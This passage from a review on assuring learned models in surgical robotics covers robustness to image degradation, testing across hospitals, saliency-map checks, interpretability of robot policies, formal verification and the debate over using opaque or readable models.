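| Fog | 0.866 | 0.884 | 0.969 |
| Dim light | 0.782 | 0.678 | 0.941 |

After training on images with blood and fog, UNet++ outlined instruments in such images almost as well as in clear ones. The instruments had been visible enough to outline, but the first version had not been trained on such images. UNet++ still did worse in dim light, probably because the images had lost information that training could not restore. The test used only three sequences of movement, so the exact scores may not hold elsewhere.

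In *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos*, Rashid, Imam and colleagues (August 2026) instead used software to degrade the images. They tested three models that match surgical video to written descriptions. On clear videos of gallbladder surgery, the models named the phase of the operation correctly 39% to 44% of the time. With simulated smoke, accuracy fell to about 7%. Accuracy was already poor on clear video, the smoke was severe and there were only five test videos, so the result shows how badly such models can fail but not how often they would in practice. Tuning one model on a small set of clear, labelled videos raised its accuracy in smoke to 39%, but its accuracy with motion blur was still only 17%.

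A model may also fail without any sign. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) degraded images from robotic surgery and checked whether an outlining model was less certain when its outlines were wrong. Its uncertainty separated wrong outlines from correct ones with a ROC-AUC of only 0.594, where 0.5 is guessing. A robot that stopped only when the model reported low confidence would have missed many of these errors.

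### Testing for shifts before use

A careful developer keeps whole hospitals out of the training data. If six hospitals contribute, the developer can train on five, test on the sixth and repeat until each hospital has been used for testing once. The lowest of the six scores matters as much as the average. The developer also needs at least one hospital whose data nobody has used to choose between designs.

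The sample size for predicting how a model will do at a new hospital is the number of hospitals where it has been tested. Suppose a model meets its limit at all ten test hospitals. Even if those ten were a random sample, the calculation used for test runs gives a 95% upper bound of 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) on the share of hospitals where the model would miss the limit. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 hospitals without a miss. Few developers can test at that many, so a new hospital should also test the model on its own recordings before relying on it.

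A local test will catch a drop like the one in London within a few operations, but it is much less useful for detecting rare errors. If a shift raised the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, a hospital that checked 100 operations would have only a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Evaluators also need to break down results by type of patient, procedure and hospital. In *Scaling Video Pretraining for Surgical Foundation Models* (2026), training on varied surgical video raised average accuracy across several fields by 5.43 percentage points. In the weakest field, cataract surgery, accuracy rose only from 19.09% to 22.23%. A cataract surgeon who saw only the average could not tell how poorly the model performed in that field.

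Rare conditions need separate tests, because a random sample may include no cases of heavy bleeding or unusual ducts. A developer can collect such cases deliberately or recreate them, as Ding and colleagues did. Testing on them gives a failure rate for that condition. To calculate a rate for all patients, the evaluator has to know how common the condition is and use the weighted sum given earlier. Mascagni and colleagues add that a validation study should document the cases in which the model failed, so that users know when not to rely on it.

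### Pooling data from many hospitals

The obvious remedy is to train on more varied data. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined 780 hours of video and robot movements from more than 50 institutions and 20 types of robot. They further trained an existing general-purpose robot policy on the surgical part of the data, then tuned both the original and the new version on the same sewing task.

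With an unfamiliar wound layout and different lighting, the version trained on the pooled data succeeded in 54% of subtasks on average, compared with 30% for the original and 5% for ACT, a smaller policy trained only on the sewing data. The paper gives the number of attempts per subtask as 10 in one place and 20 in another, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the pooled version did better, as expected. Even in the familiar setup, it completed the whole suture in only 5 of 20 attempts, though the other policies never did.

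Variety in training data seems to matter more than volume, but it doesn't always help. In *SurgVIL* (2026), adding open-source surgical videos to 500 in-house demonstrations of a needle task made policies more successful on animal tissue. Doubling the in-house demonstrations helped slightly on the practice pad but made results worse elsewhere. In *SurgAtlas* (2026), a model trained on both open and keyhole surgery scored best on familiar kinds of video, but a model trained on open surgery alone did better on outside recordings from cameras worn on surgeons' heads.

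Critics doubt that a large pool of data is necessarily representative. Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* describes a debate over whether pooling reduces bias or produces a uniform model that misses differences between patients and inherits the peculiarities of the robots that collected the data. The *Open-H-Embodiment* data partly support this concern. One manufacturer, CMR Surgical, supplied 489 of the 780 hours, although Nelson and colleagues limited its largest contribution to 20% of training steps. Most recordings also show successful work, so a policy trained on them has few examples of failure to learn from. Mascagni and colleagues note that surgical datasets generally come from a few academic centres in rich countries.

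Privacy is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues kept their three hospitals' recordings separate for ethical reasons. Federated learning can help because each hospital trains the model on its own computers and shares the weight changes but not the videos.

Pooling data is still worth doing, since a model trained on data that includes smoke and several surgical techniques is less likely to fail on them. But the model still needs an outside test, and pooling can make that test harder to arrange because each hospital that joins leaves fewer to test on.

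### Which differences will matter

Opacity makes it hard to decide what to test. If an engineer had written a rule that identified instruments by their grey colour, a colleague could read it and predict that blood would cause errors. Nobody can predict such problems by reading the weights of UNet++ and nnU-Net. Both networks scored 0.970 on clear images, and only a test with fake blood showed that one would drop to 0.931 and the other to 0.752. Ding and colleagues found that making networks larger did little to improve robustness, and they say the lack of interpretability makes it very difficult to deliberately design a robust network.

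An evaluator therefore has to guess which differences might matter and test each one, and can easily miss one that leads to a patient's injury. A readable model would leave fewer differences to test, because the evaluator could look up which cues the model uses and check whether they are still reliable at the new hospital. The evaluator would still need recordings from that hospital, and reading the model would not make a dark image clearer.

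## Inspecting a learned model and the limits that opacity sets

Engineers who build conventional safety-critical software examine the program itself as well as testing it. This can justify more confidence than any practical number of test runs. The usual ways of examining a program mostly fail for a learned model, and the substitutes researchers have developed are weaker.

### Checks on ordinary code

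A hand-written rule might stop a robot when the tip of its instrument comes within two millimetres of a marked boundary. Work on such a rule begins with a written requirement. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, ask for requirements that are well-defined, complete and valid. For the stopping rule, someone would have to define which point counts as the tip, specify what the robot does if its position sensor fails, and show that two millimetres is enough to protect the tissue.

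Engineers then trace each requirement to the code that implements it, here a line such as "if distance < 2, stop". This exposes missing functions and any code that needs explaining because no requirement calls for it. A colleague reviewing the line might notice, for example, that the sensor reports centimetres while the code assumes millimetres. Testers run it at 1.9 and 2.1 millimetres to check that it stops at the first distance and continues at the second. For the most critical properties, engineers sometimes prove that the program stops at every distance below 2 millimetres. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sets out how manufacturers should plan and document their development work. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* lists it among the standards that research on learned surgical policies still needs to align with.

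Suppose a learned model has to find the cystic duct, which is the gallbladder's duct. The team can still write the requirement as a sentence, but the training program uses labelled pictures instead, so a kind of duct that is missing from the pictures is in effect missing from the requirement.

Tracing a requirement to specific weights is even harder. Nobody can point to the weights that implement "do not label the main bile duct as the cystic duct", because each weight affects the output for many images. A reviewer who opens the file finds millions of numbers and can't spot an error among them the way they could spot a mix-up of centimetres and millimetres in code.

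Branch coverage is too easy to achieve with a learned model to be a useful measure of testing. The program that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds, so a single image can execute nearly every line. Testers could instead track the network's units, many of which either output zero (off) or pass on a positive number (on). But 1,000 such units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations, far more than anyone could test.

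Conventional checks still work for the software around the model, such as the code that loads images and passes the output to the robot. For a learned sensor, the template by Bloomfield and colleagues draws on real and simulated trials and on evidence about development, such as whether the training data were adequate. Engineers also list "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and try to answer each one. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, complained that machine learning had no equivalent of the framework engineers use to reason about failures in bridges and nuclear plants. Templates like these supply part of such a framework, but evidence that a team trained its model carefully is less direct than evidence of how the model turns a picture into an output.

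### Heat maps and their tests

A heat map, or saliency map, is a popular way to explain the output of an image model. It colours the picture according to how much each part influenced the output. One method calculates, for every pixel xᵢ, the slope

∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the model's score for "cystic duct". The slope gives the change in the score for a slight change in that pixel, and the map shows large slopes as bright spots.

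A heat map is faithful if it marks all the regions that substantially influenced the output and no others. People cannot judge this by eye. A surgeon expects the duct to matter, so a map that outlines the duct looks right even if the model used something else.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for saliency maps. The first replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which should change the map because it erases what the model learned. The second trains a model on randomly shuffled labels, which leaves it nothing meaningful to learn, and checks that its maps no longer highlight the features that matter for the real task. Some popular methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the data. The paper compares these methods to edge detection, a simple image-processing technique that outlines objects without any training.

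*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods in that study fully passed. Many gave sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that was trained on random labels and could do no better than guess. Similarly, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method that multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value and still showed the outline of a bird after the network's weights were made random. The slopes alone changed a great deal, as they should. But the book treats these checks as a minimum for any explanation method, so passing them does not show that a map is faithful.

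A more direct test is to cover the highlighted parts of the image. *Soft-CAM* (2025), a study of medical images, divides each image into patches of 33 by 33 pixels and covers the most highlighted patches first. If the model's confidence drops quickly, those patches influenced the output. However, a covered patch may not resemble anything in the training images, so the model may lose confidence because of the cover rather than the missing tissue.

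Another test avoids this problem by removing the highlighted pixels from the training images and training a new classifier on what is left. If the pixels carried important information, the new classifier should be much less accurate. Two masking-based methods passed both this test and the random-weights test in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). But the test measures what a new classifier can learn from the remaining pixels, and a hospital needs to know which pixels the model in its own robot uses.

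*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes earlier work in which several methods ranked pixels hardly better than chance and imperceptible changes to an image could alter its heat map. It also notes that the results of deletion tests depend on patch size, on what replaces the patches, and on whether the tester tracks the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. A manufacturer could therefore make a method look more faithful by choosing a favourable test.

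Even a faithful heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the model's output. If the map highlights the duct, it does not show which of the duct's visible features the model used. Heat maps are more useful for finding mistakes. If a map highlights background organs when the model identifies an instrument, the model may be relying on a shortcut, which the developer can test for. However, a map without this pattern does not rule out shortcuts.

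### Naming concepts inside a policy

Concept-based explanations describe a model's internal state in terms people already use, such as "gripper near the bowl". They could help show whether a policy that clipped the wrong duct misidentified the duct or moved badly. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tried to make a similar distinction for robots that handle household objects. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early.

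As a policy processes an image, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number usually mixes several meanings. The team therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum:

activations ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Each u is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each α is that feature's current strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises large strengths, so nearly all of them are zero at any one time. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one thing the policy represents.

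The team fixed a list of concepts in advance and had a simulator label each frame with the concepts that were true in it. They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, and they accepted the name only if it passed the same test on new runs. For a policy called OpenVLA, the new runs included a task the team had not used before.

A feature that is active at the right moments may still have no effect on the robot. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about image models, where similarity among the images that most strongly activate a feature does not show that the feature influences the output. To test for an effect, Ahmed and colleagues fixed features at a high value while the robot moved in simulation. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, the share of steps in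 which the robot moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

The same intervention had the opposite effect in another policy, π0.5. Turning up the feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions and argue that the name is still correct. But an engineer who relied on the name to correct the robot's movement would have made the error worse.

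The explanations of failures were much less accurate than the names. A language model turned the record of active features into a short note on each failed attempt. For OpenVLA, its answers about basic facts, such as whether the policy had registered a grasp, matched the record 85% to 89% of the time, but the notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. For a physical robot placing a pot and a lid on a stove, the notes were right in three of the eight failures that the team could score. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which covered too few stages of the task.

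That explanation is plausible, but a longer list would take a lot of work to produce for surgery. A simulator can automatically label every frame by whether its gripper is touching a bowl, whereas a surgeon would have to label the tissue in real video. Researchers also disagree about how many features are general enough to name. Earlier work by Swann and colleagues found that at most one feature in ten was general and that the rest responded to narrow sets of scenes. Ahmed and colleagues, who cite that work, argue that its method lost information by averaging the activations for each frame.

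### Tracing and changing a policy's computations

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) describe their work as the first to interpret and steer these robot policies through their internal representations. They linked units inside one such model, OpenVLA, to words such as "fast" and "slow". In simulation, activating the "fast" units moved the robot's hand 28% farther on average than activating the "slow" ones. But the researchers say such methods fall far short of classical robotics, where engineers work from explicit models of motion and control.

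Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, went further and replaced whole sets of activations in six policies across more than 420,000 runs. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them while the robot was in a different scene with a different instruction. With π0.5, the robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated trials. The effect was weaker in some other policies, at 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5.

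The team repeated the experiment with a real robot arm and moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper even if nothing was there. Without the inserted activations, the policy went to the object's new position. The activations therefore appear to contain the coordinates of a movement rather than an idea such as "pick up the block".

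No two patients have their ducts in exactly the same place, so a surgical policy that stores movements as coordinates depends entirely on its visual part to choose the right ones. An evaluator who knew that a policy stored movements this way would test it with the tissue in many positions. Grant and colleagues also found that π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 trials when instructed not to, another hazard that a developer could test for directly.

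An account of a policy can also seem accurate but leave out something essential. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on several layers of OpenVLA and π0.5. They then replaced each layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the simulated robot continue.

| Policy and layer | Variation in activations that the reconstruction captured | Success, original | Success, reconstruction |
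|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5, movement part, layer 11 | 98.4% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

The robot never succeeded with the most accurate reconstruction in the table, although the least accurate one did no harm. Jin and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is fragile because it chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed steps, so a small error can make it choose the wrong step, and later errors add to the first. An engineer who studied only the features at layer 16 could account for 99.9% of the variation and still miss what the policy needed to work.

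Removing a suspicious feature may not remove the behaviour. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features, they saw no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, probably because several features carry the same information. But when Jin and colleagues switched off single high-ranking features in the part of π0.5 that produces movement, success usually fell to almost zero. On a real robot, they limited the strength of their changes because badly chosen values could cause large, dangerous movements.

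A safety guarantee would have to show that no image a surgical robot could receive leads to a dangerous movement. This research shows that certain features influence certain movements in tests with objects such as bowls, blocks and toys rather than tissue. It can help evaluators choose better tests, but it cannot yet rule out a failure nobody has thought of.

### Proving a property for a range of images

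Formal verification can rule out every failure of a specified kind. A network's weights may have no readable meaning, but they still define an exact formula, and a computer can prove statements about its output. Suppose that f(x) is the force that a policy commands for image x. Engineers might want to prove that small changes in the image cannot make the force excessive:

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, f(x′) < F

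Here ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel, and F is the force limit. Testing cannot cover the infinitely many images that satisfy the condition, so a proof uses ranges instead.

Take an invented network with two pixels, a and b, and one internal unit:

h = max(0, 2a − b), force = 2h + 0.5 newtons

If the original pixels are 0.5 and 0.2 and ε is 0.1, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. So 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the force between 1.5 and 2.7 newtons. This proves that the force stays below a limit of 3 newtons for every allowed pair of pixels.

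In a larger network, ranges calculated this way often become too wide. For example, if c lies between 0 and 1, simple range arithmetic puts c − c between −1 and 1, even though the answer is always 0. Verification programs therefore track how values depend on one another, or split the problem into cases according to which units are on. They either prove the property or find a counterexample, unless they run out of time or memory first.

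*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to policies that steer a camera through a simulated colon. Pushing the camera into the colon wall can perforate the colon. The wall looks bright when the camera's light is close, so the paper uses brightness as a sign of danger.

They reduced each camera image to a grid of four by four squares, with one brightness value between 0 and 1 per square. From these 16 numbers, the policy chose to turn up, down, left or right, or to go straight. One safety property was:

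if the squares at the top are between 0.8 and 1 and the others are between 0 and 0.6, the policy does not choose "up"

Three similar properties covered the other directions. The team used a program called VeriNet to search for any set of 16 numbers that met the condition but led to the forbidden turn. They checked the 300 best policies trained with standard reinforcement learning and the 300 best trained with a method that also limited the camera's contact with the wall.

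| Forbidden turn | Standard policies that broke the rule | Constrained policies that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up towards a bright area | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Down towards a bright area | 246 of 300 | 198 of 300 |
| Left towards a bright area | 80 of 300 | 53 of 300 |
| Right towards a bright area | 167 of 300 | 161 of 300 |
| **Policies that broke none of the four rules** | **0** | **3** |

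Corsi and colleagues report that both methods reached the end of every simulated colon, so ordinary testing would have given no reason to reject the policies. In one case, a change of 0.18 in a single square turned a safe choice into a dangerous one. The camera might never produce the exact 16 numbers in a counterexample. But when the team mapped where one standard policy broke the rules, many of the places were at sharp bends, which every colonoscopy has to pass.

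For the three policies that passed, the proof is stronger than any test result because it covers every combination of brightness values in the stated ranges. But it doesn't cover values outside those ranges. If the squares at the top measured 0.7, for example, none of the four rules would apply. The proof is also about brightness rather than the wall itself, so it offers no protection where fluid or a shadow darkens the wall. Corsi and colleagues left fluids, polyps, movements of the colon and changes in lighting for later work.

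### Network size and nearby images

Corsi and colleagues used only 16 numbers as input, partly because verification takes so much computation for full images. A high-definition colour frame has about 6.2 million numbers (1,920 × 1,080 × 3). *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the size of the model and its input as the main limitation of methods that search for a definite yes or no. Each internal unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so the worst-case work grows exponentially with the number of these units.

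A proof about one image also covers only images very similar to it. Saria and Subbaswamy note that verification gives yes-or-no answers about individual pairs of inputs and outputs. If ε allows each pixel to change by 1%, the proof covers slight camera noise. The next patient's anatomy will change many pixels by far more, so even thousands of such proofs give little assurance for that patient.

Dong and colleagues argue that requiring zero failures is unnecessary and unrealistic, and that engineers should instead estimate what proportion of images close to a given input a model gets wrong. They combine these estimates with data on how often each kind of input occurs in use. This method is more practical for large models, but it gives a probability rather than a proof. Like the statistical tests, it also depends on knowing which cases the robot will meet.

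### Defining a duct in pixels

Faster computers would help engineers verify larger networks, but would not help them specify what to prove. A force limit is easy to state because force is a number. To prove that a robot never clips the wrong duct, engineers would first need a formula that determines which pixels in any image show the cystic duct. Nobody has such a formula, and if someone did, the robot could use it to find the duct instead of a learned model.

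Anatomists define the cystic duct by what it connects, the gallbladder and the main bile duct, but one or both ends may lie outside the picture or under fat. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for this operation, warns that recognising what is visible is not the same as knowing the complete three-dimensional anatomy, especially if a duct is hidden, compressed or inflamed. In such cases, a single frame may not contain enough information to identify the duct.

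Surgeons do have a written standard for deciding when it is safe to clip and cut, called the critical view of safety. *Cholec80-CVS*, a public dataset built around this standard, lists its three criteria:

- the surgeon can clearly see only two structures connected to the gallbladder
- the lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the liver
- the triangle between the ducts and the liver is completely clear of tissue that could hide them.

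These criteria work for surgeons because surgeons already know what counts as a structure and what "clearly" means. A verification program needs numerical definitions of both. Mascagni and colleagues point out that even experts label surgical images differently, so their labels do not provide an exact definition either.

For an image that a surgeon has labelled, engineers can still try to prove a weaker guarantee, that the model gives the same label to every image within a small distance ε of it. If they succeed, slight noise will not change a correct answer for that image, but the proof does not cover unlabelled images outside that range.

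The property that engineers cannot specify is the most important one in this operation. Mascagni and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries. In 97% of cases, the main cause was a visual illusion that led the surgeon to mistake the main duct for the cystic duct. Poor technical skill accounted for only 3%. Proving that a robot's force stays within limits would therefore do little to prevent the typical injury.

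### Splitting the task into parts

Developers can reduce opacity by using a learned model only where they cannot write a rule. Mascagni and colleagues describe EndoDigest, a system that produces short video records of the critical events in an operation. A learned model recognises the stages of the operation, and hand-written rules use its output to locate the events. The researchers say that the combination works well even if individual parts are imperfect, and that a study at several hospitals has validated the system.

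An auditor can read EndoDigest's rules and test its learned part separately. If an excerpt shows the wrong moment, the auditor can compare the recognised stages with the video. The learned model failed if the stages are wrong, and otherwise the rules did. A single policy that goes straight from video to movement does not allow this comparison. Mascagni and colleagues argue that modular designs are easier to validate and audit for this reason, and that they are also easier to reuse in other operations.

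In the rabbit experiment by Yee and colleagues, the robot used a separate model to recognise the phase of the operation, so the team could measure that model's errors and have the surgeon supply the phase instead. If one network had done everything, the same weakness might have appeared only as unexplained bad movements.

Another design, DeepCVS, first outlines the anatomy and then judges whether the image meets the criteria for the critical view. Mascagni and colleagues report that its performance approached that of expert raters. A surgeon could check the outlines and reject the judgement if the wrong tube were labelled "cystic duct". This makes errors easier to find, but both stages are learned models and remain opaque.

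A developer who splits a task has to decide what information passes from one part to the next, and the later part cannot use anything the earlier one leaves out. Many older systems for steering a camera through the colon first find the darkest region of the image, which is usually the deepest, and then use a written rule to steer towards it. Corsi and colleagues explain that this can drive the camera into the inner wall at a tight bend. The rules also work poorly when the estimate of the darkest region jumps suddenly. For these reasons they chose a single learned policy, although they did not test it against one of these two-part systems.

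More parts also mean more work, because each needs its own requirements, labelled data and tests, and the developer still has to test the complete system.

The part of the system that recognises anatomy remains opaque, and how much that matters depends on how the system uses its output. EndoDigest can tolerate some errors because an excerpt that starts slightly early may still show the event. A robot could follow a readable rule such as "close the clip on whatever the model labels as the cystic duct", but its recognition model would still have to meet the limit of one wrong identification in 8,000.

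## Deciding whether trial results can replace an understanding of the model

The maker of a gallbladder robot cannot fully determine from inspection how its recognition model finds the duct, but a clinical trial could show how often the robot injures patients. Doctors already rely on trials when they prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, and some philosophers and physicians would judge learned models by the same standard. Others argue that high-stakes decisions require models people can understand.

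### The case for judging by results

The philosopher Alex John London compared machine learning systems with drugs in 2019. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, identify three features that London finds in both medicine and machine learning. Both rely on associations, neither needs a theory of why an association holds, and the mechanism behind it is often opaque. Medical researchers deal with these gaps by running randomised trials, in which they assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the results.

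One of London's examples is aspirin, which doctors prescribed as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes the physician Eric Topol's example of electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective for severe depression although nobody knows why. The paper also describes the argument that other people's minds are about as opaque as learned models. A surgeon can give reasons for calling a strand the cystic duct, but nobody can check whether those reasons produced the judgement.

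London also argues that a readable model can be less accurate than an opaque one, and that accuracy should then take priority. Suppose an opaque model caused 10 duct injuries in 10,000 operations and a readable one caused 15. A hospital that insisted on the readable model would accept five more injuries per 10,000 operations and would have to explain what patients gained in return.

A dispute about pneumonia tests this view. Caruana and colleagues described a model that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die. Their death rate was low because hospitals had treated them aggressively, so a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed urgent care could have neglected them. Caruana and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer simpler, readable models. London replied that the data recorded deaths under existing treatment and could not show who would die without it. Ratti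 and Zuchowski agree, and say that proper documentation of the data could have exposed the mismatch. That is probably right, but someone has to think of checking the documentation for this problem, whereas a readable model would show "asthma lowers the risk" even to a doctor who was not looking for it.

Other critics question how much explanations help doctors. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argued that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not judge a single output, and that thorough validation should come first. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Ghassemi and colleagues reason that users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for the patient in front of them, and so fall back on intuition.

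Cinà and colleagues reply that this depends on the data. If an explanation highlights a patient's blood glucose, a doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it is relevant. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so highlighting a kidney in an image does not show that the model recognised a kidney. A surgical robot works mainly from images, so the criticism applies to it almost fully.

A plausible explanation could even make a supervising surgeon less careful. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, which covers explainable AI in surgery, warns that explanations can create false confidence in the operating room. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. But *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team. A manufacturer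 could settle this for its own robot with a comparison proposed in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*. Surgeons would work from the same model outputs with and without explanations, and the manufacturer would count the errors they caught in each case.

### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations of opaque models, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build models people can understand from the start. An explanation that always matched an opaque model could replace it completely, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one output in ten, and the user does not know which one.

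Rudin denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate. The main example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates. A training program found these rules by searching for the set that minimised

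share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for complexity. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a readable stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods.

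The examples from courts, power grids and stroke records all use data in which each entry already means something, such as a person's age. Endoscope video has no such entries, so these examples do not show that a readable model could find a duct as accurately as an opaque one. Rudin accepts that opaque networks brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but argues that developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy.

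Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would only require companies to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Under the ban, a manufacturer could still sell an opaque recognition model if nobody had built an equally accurate readable one. London's argument about accuracy gives no reason to oppose the ban, because the ban would never require a hospital to use a less accurate model. Rudin and London disagree more about how often an equally accurate readable model exists, and so about how hard developers should look for one.

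### What patients need to know

Some writers on consent think good results are not enough, because patients are also entitled to reasons. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison with drugs for medical outcomes, but points out that explanations have become more important to patients as medicine has moved away from paternalism. It adds that decisions about sharing resources require reasons other people can evaluate, which an opaque model arguably cannot provide.

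Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, describe a hypothetical patient with severe swelling after breast cancer treatment. Her surgeon recommends that an AI-assisted robot, which would work by itself at certain points, take tissue from her abdomen for a transplant. Chappell and Teven say the surgeon must tell her that nobody knows exactly how the software reaches its decisions, and must explain when the automated parts take place and what the surgeon does during them.

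They doubt that the patient can give true informed consent, mainly because there isn't extensive clinical experience with the procedure. If there were evidence of better outcomes, the surgeon could recommend the robot but would still have to respect a refusal. They therefore think the patient should be told about the opacity, but they don't consider it a reason to forbid the operation.

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI became more accurate than doctors, doctors would have a prima facie duty to follow it, even though they often wouldn't understand how it works. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

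A patient consents before the operation, so an explanation of each label a duct-clipping robot assigns during surgery would come too late to help her decide. It would be more useful for her to know beforehand whether the robot is more likely to fail in someone like her. Trial results can show this for a large group, such as patients with inflamed gallbladders. But there may be no trial data for a rare combination of scarring and unusual anatomy, and then only an understanding of the model could help.

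### Where the comparison with drugs holds

The comparison works well for harms common enough for a trial to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) confirms that a randomised trial can provide strong evidence of a benefit without a complete explanation of the model. If a sufficiently large trial found fewer duct injuries with a robot than with surgeons, the model's opacity would not weaken that result for the patients and conditions in the trial.

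The result would cover only what the trial measured, so a trial showing that a robot shortens operations would provide little evidence about duct injuries. Mukundan and colleagues also stress that a trial of AI-assisted care tests the combination of model, clinicians and working routine, so a low injury rate under supervision would not show that the robot was safe alone. An average benefit would not show that every patient benefited, either.

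The comparison with drugs is much less useful for rarer failures, because no practical trial is large enough to rule them out. Drug trials can miss rare side effects for the same reason. Doctors' acceptance of drugs whose mechanism is unknown is therefore a precedent for relying on a measured failure rate, but it doesn't support a claim of near-perfect accuracy.

Software updates weaken the comparison further. A robot may receive a retrained model, which needs new evidence, whereas a tablet made this year contains the same molecule as the tablets in the original trial.

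The place of use matters for drugs as well as robots. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that a drug trial does not show that a molecule works everywhere. It shows that the molecule works within certain limits, which include the dose, the timing, the type of patient and other treatments given alongside it. A doctor then judges whether a new patient falls within them. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to document similar limits for learned models, including:

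- who may use the system, on what hardware and with what kind of data
- how it performs overall and for important subgroups
- which decisions it should support, with evidence that it helps with them.

For the gallbladder robot, this record would list the cameras, hospitals and types of patient in the trial, which would help a new hospital spot obvious differences. But it is hard to know which of countless other differences to record. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms. As the virus mutates, the symptoms change and the model becomes less accurate. People can foresee this only if they know that the model relies on those symptoms or can connect how it works to what they know about the disease.

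In images, the cue a model relies on may be something no doctor would consider. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. A trial at hospitals that used the same machines could have given a good result that did not hold elsewhere. A drug's effect can also depend on unknown conditions, but not on the text printed on an X-ray.

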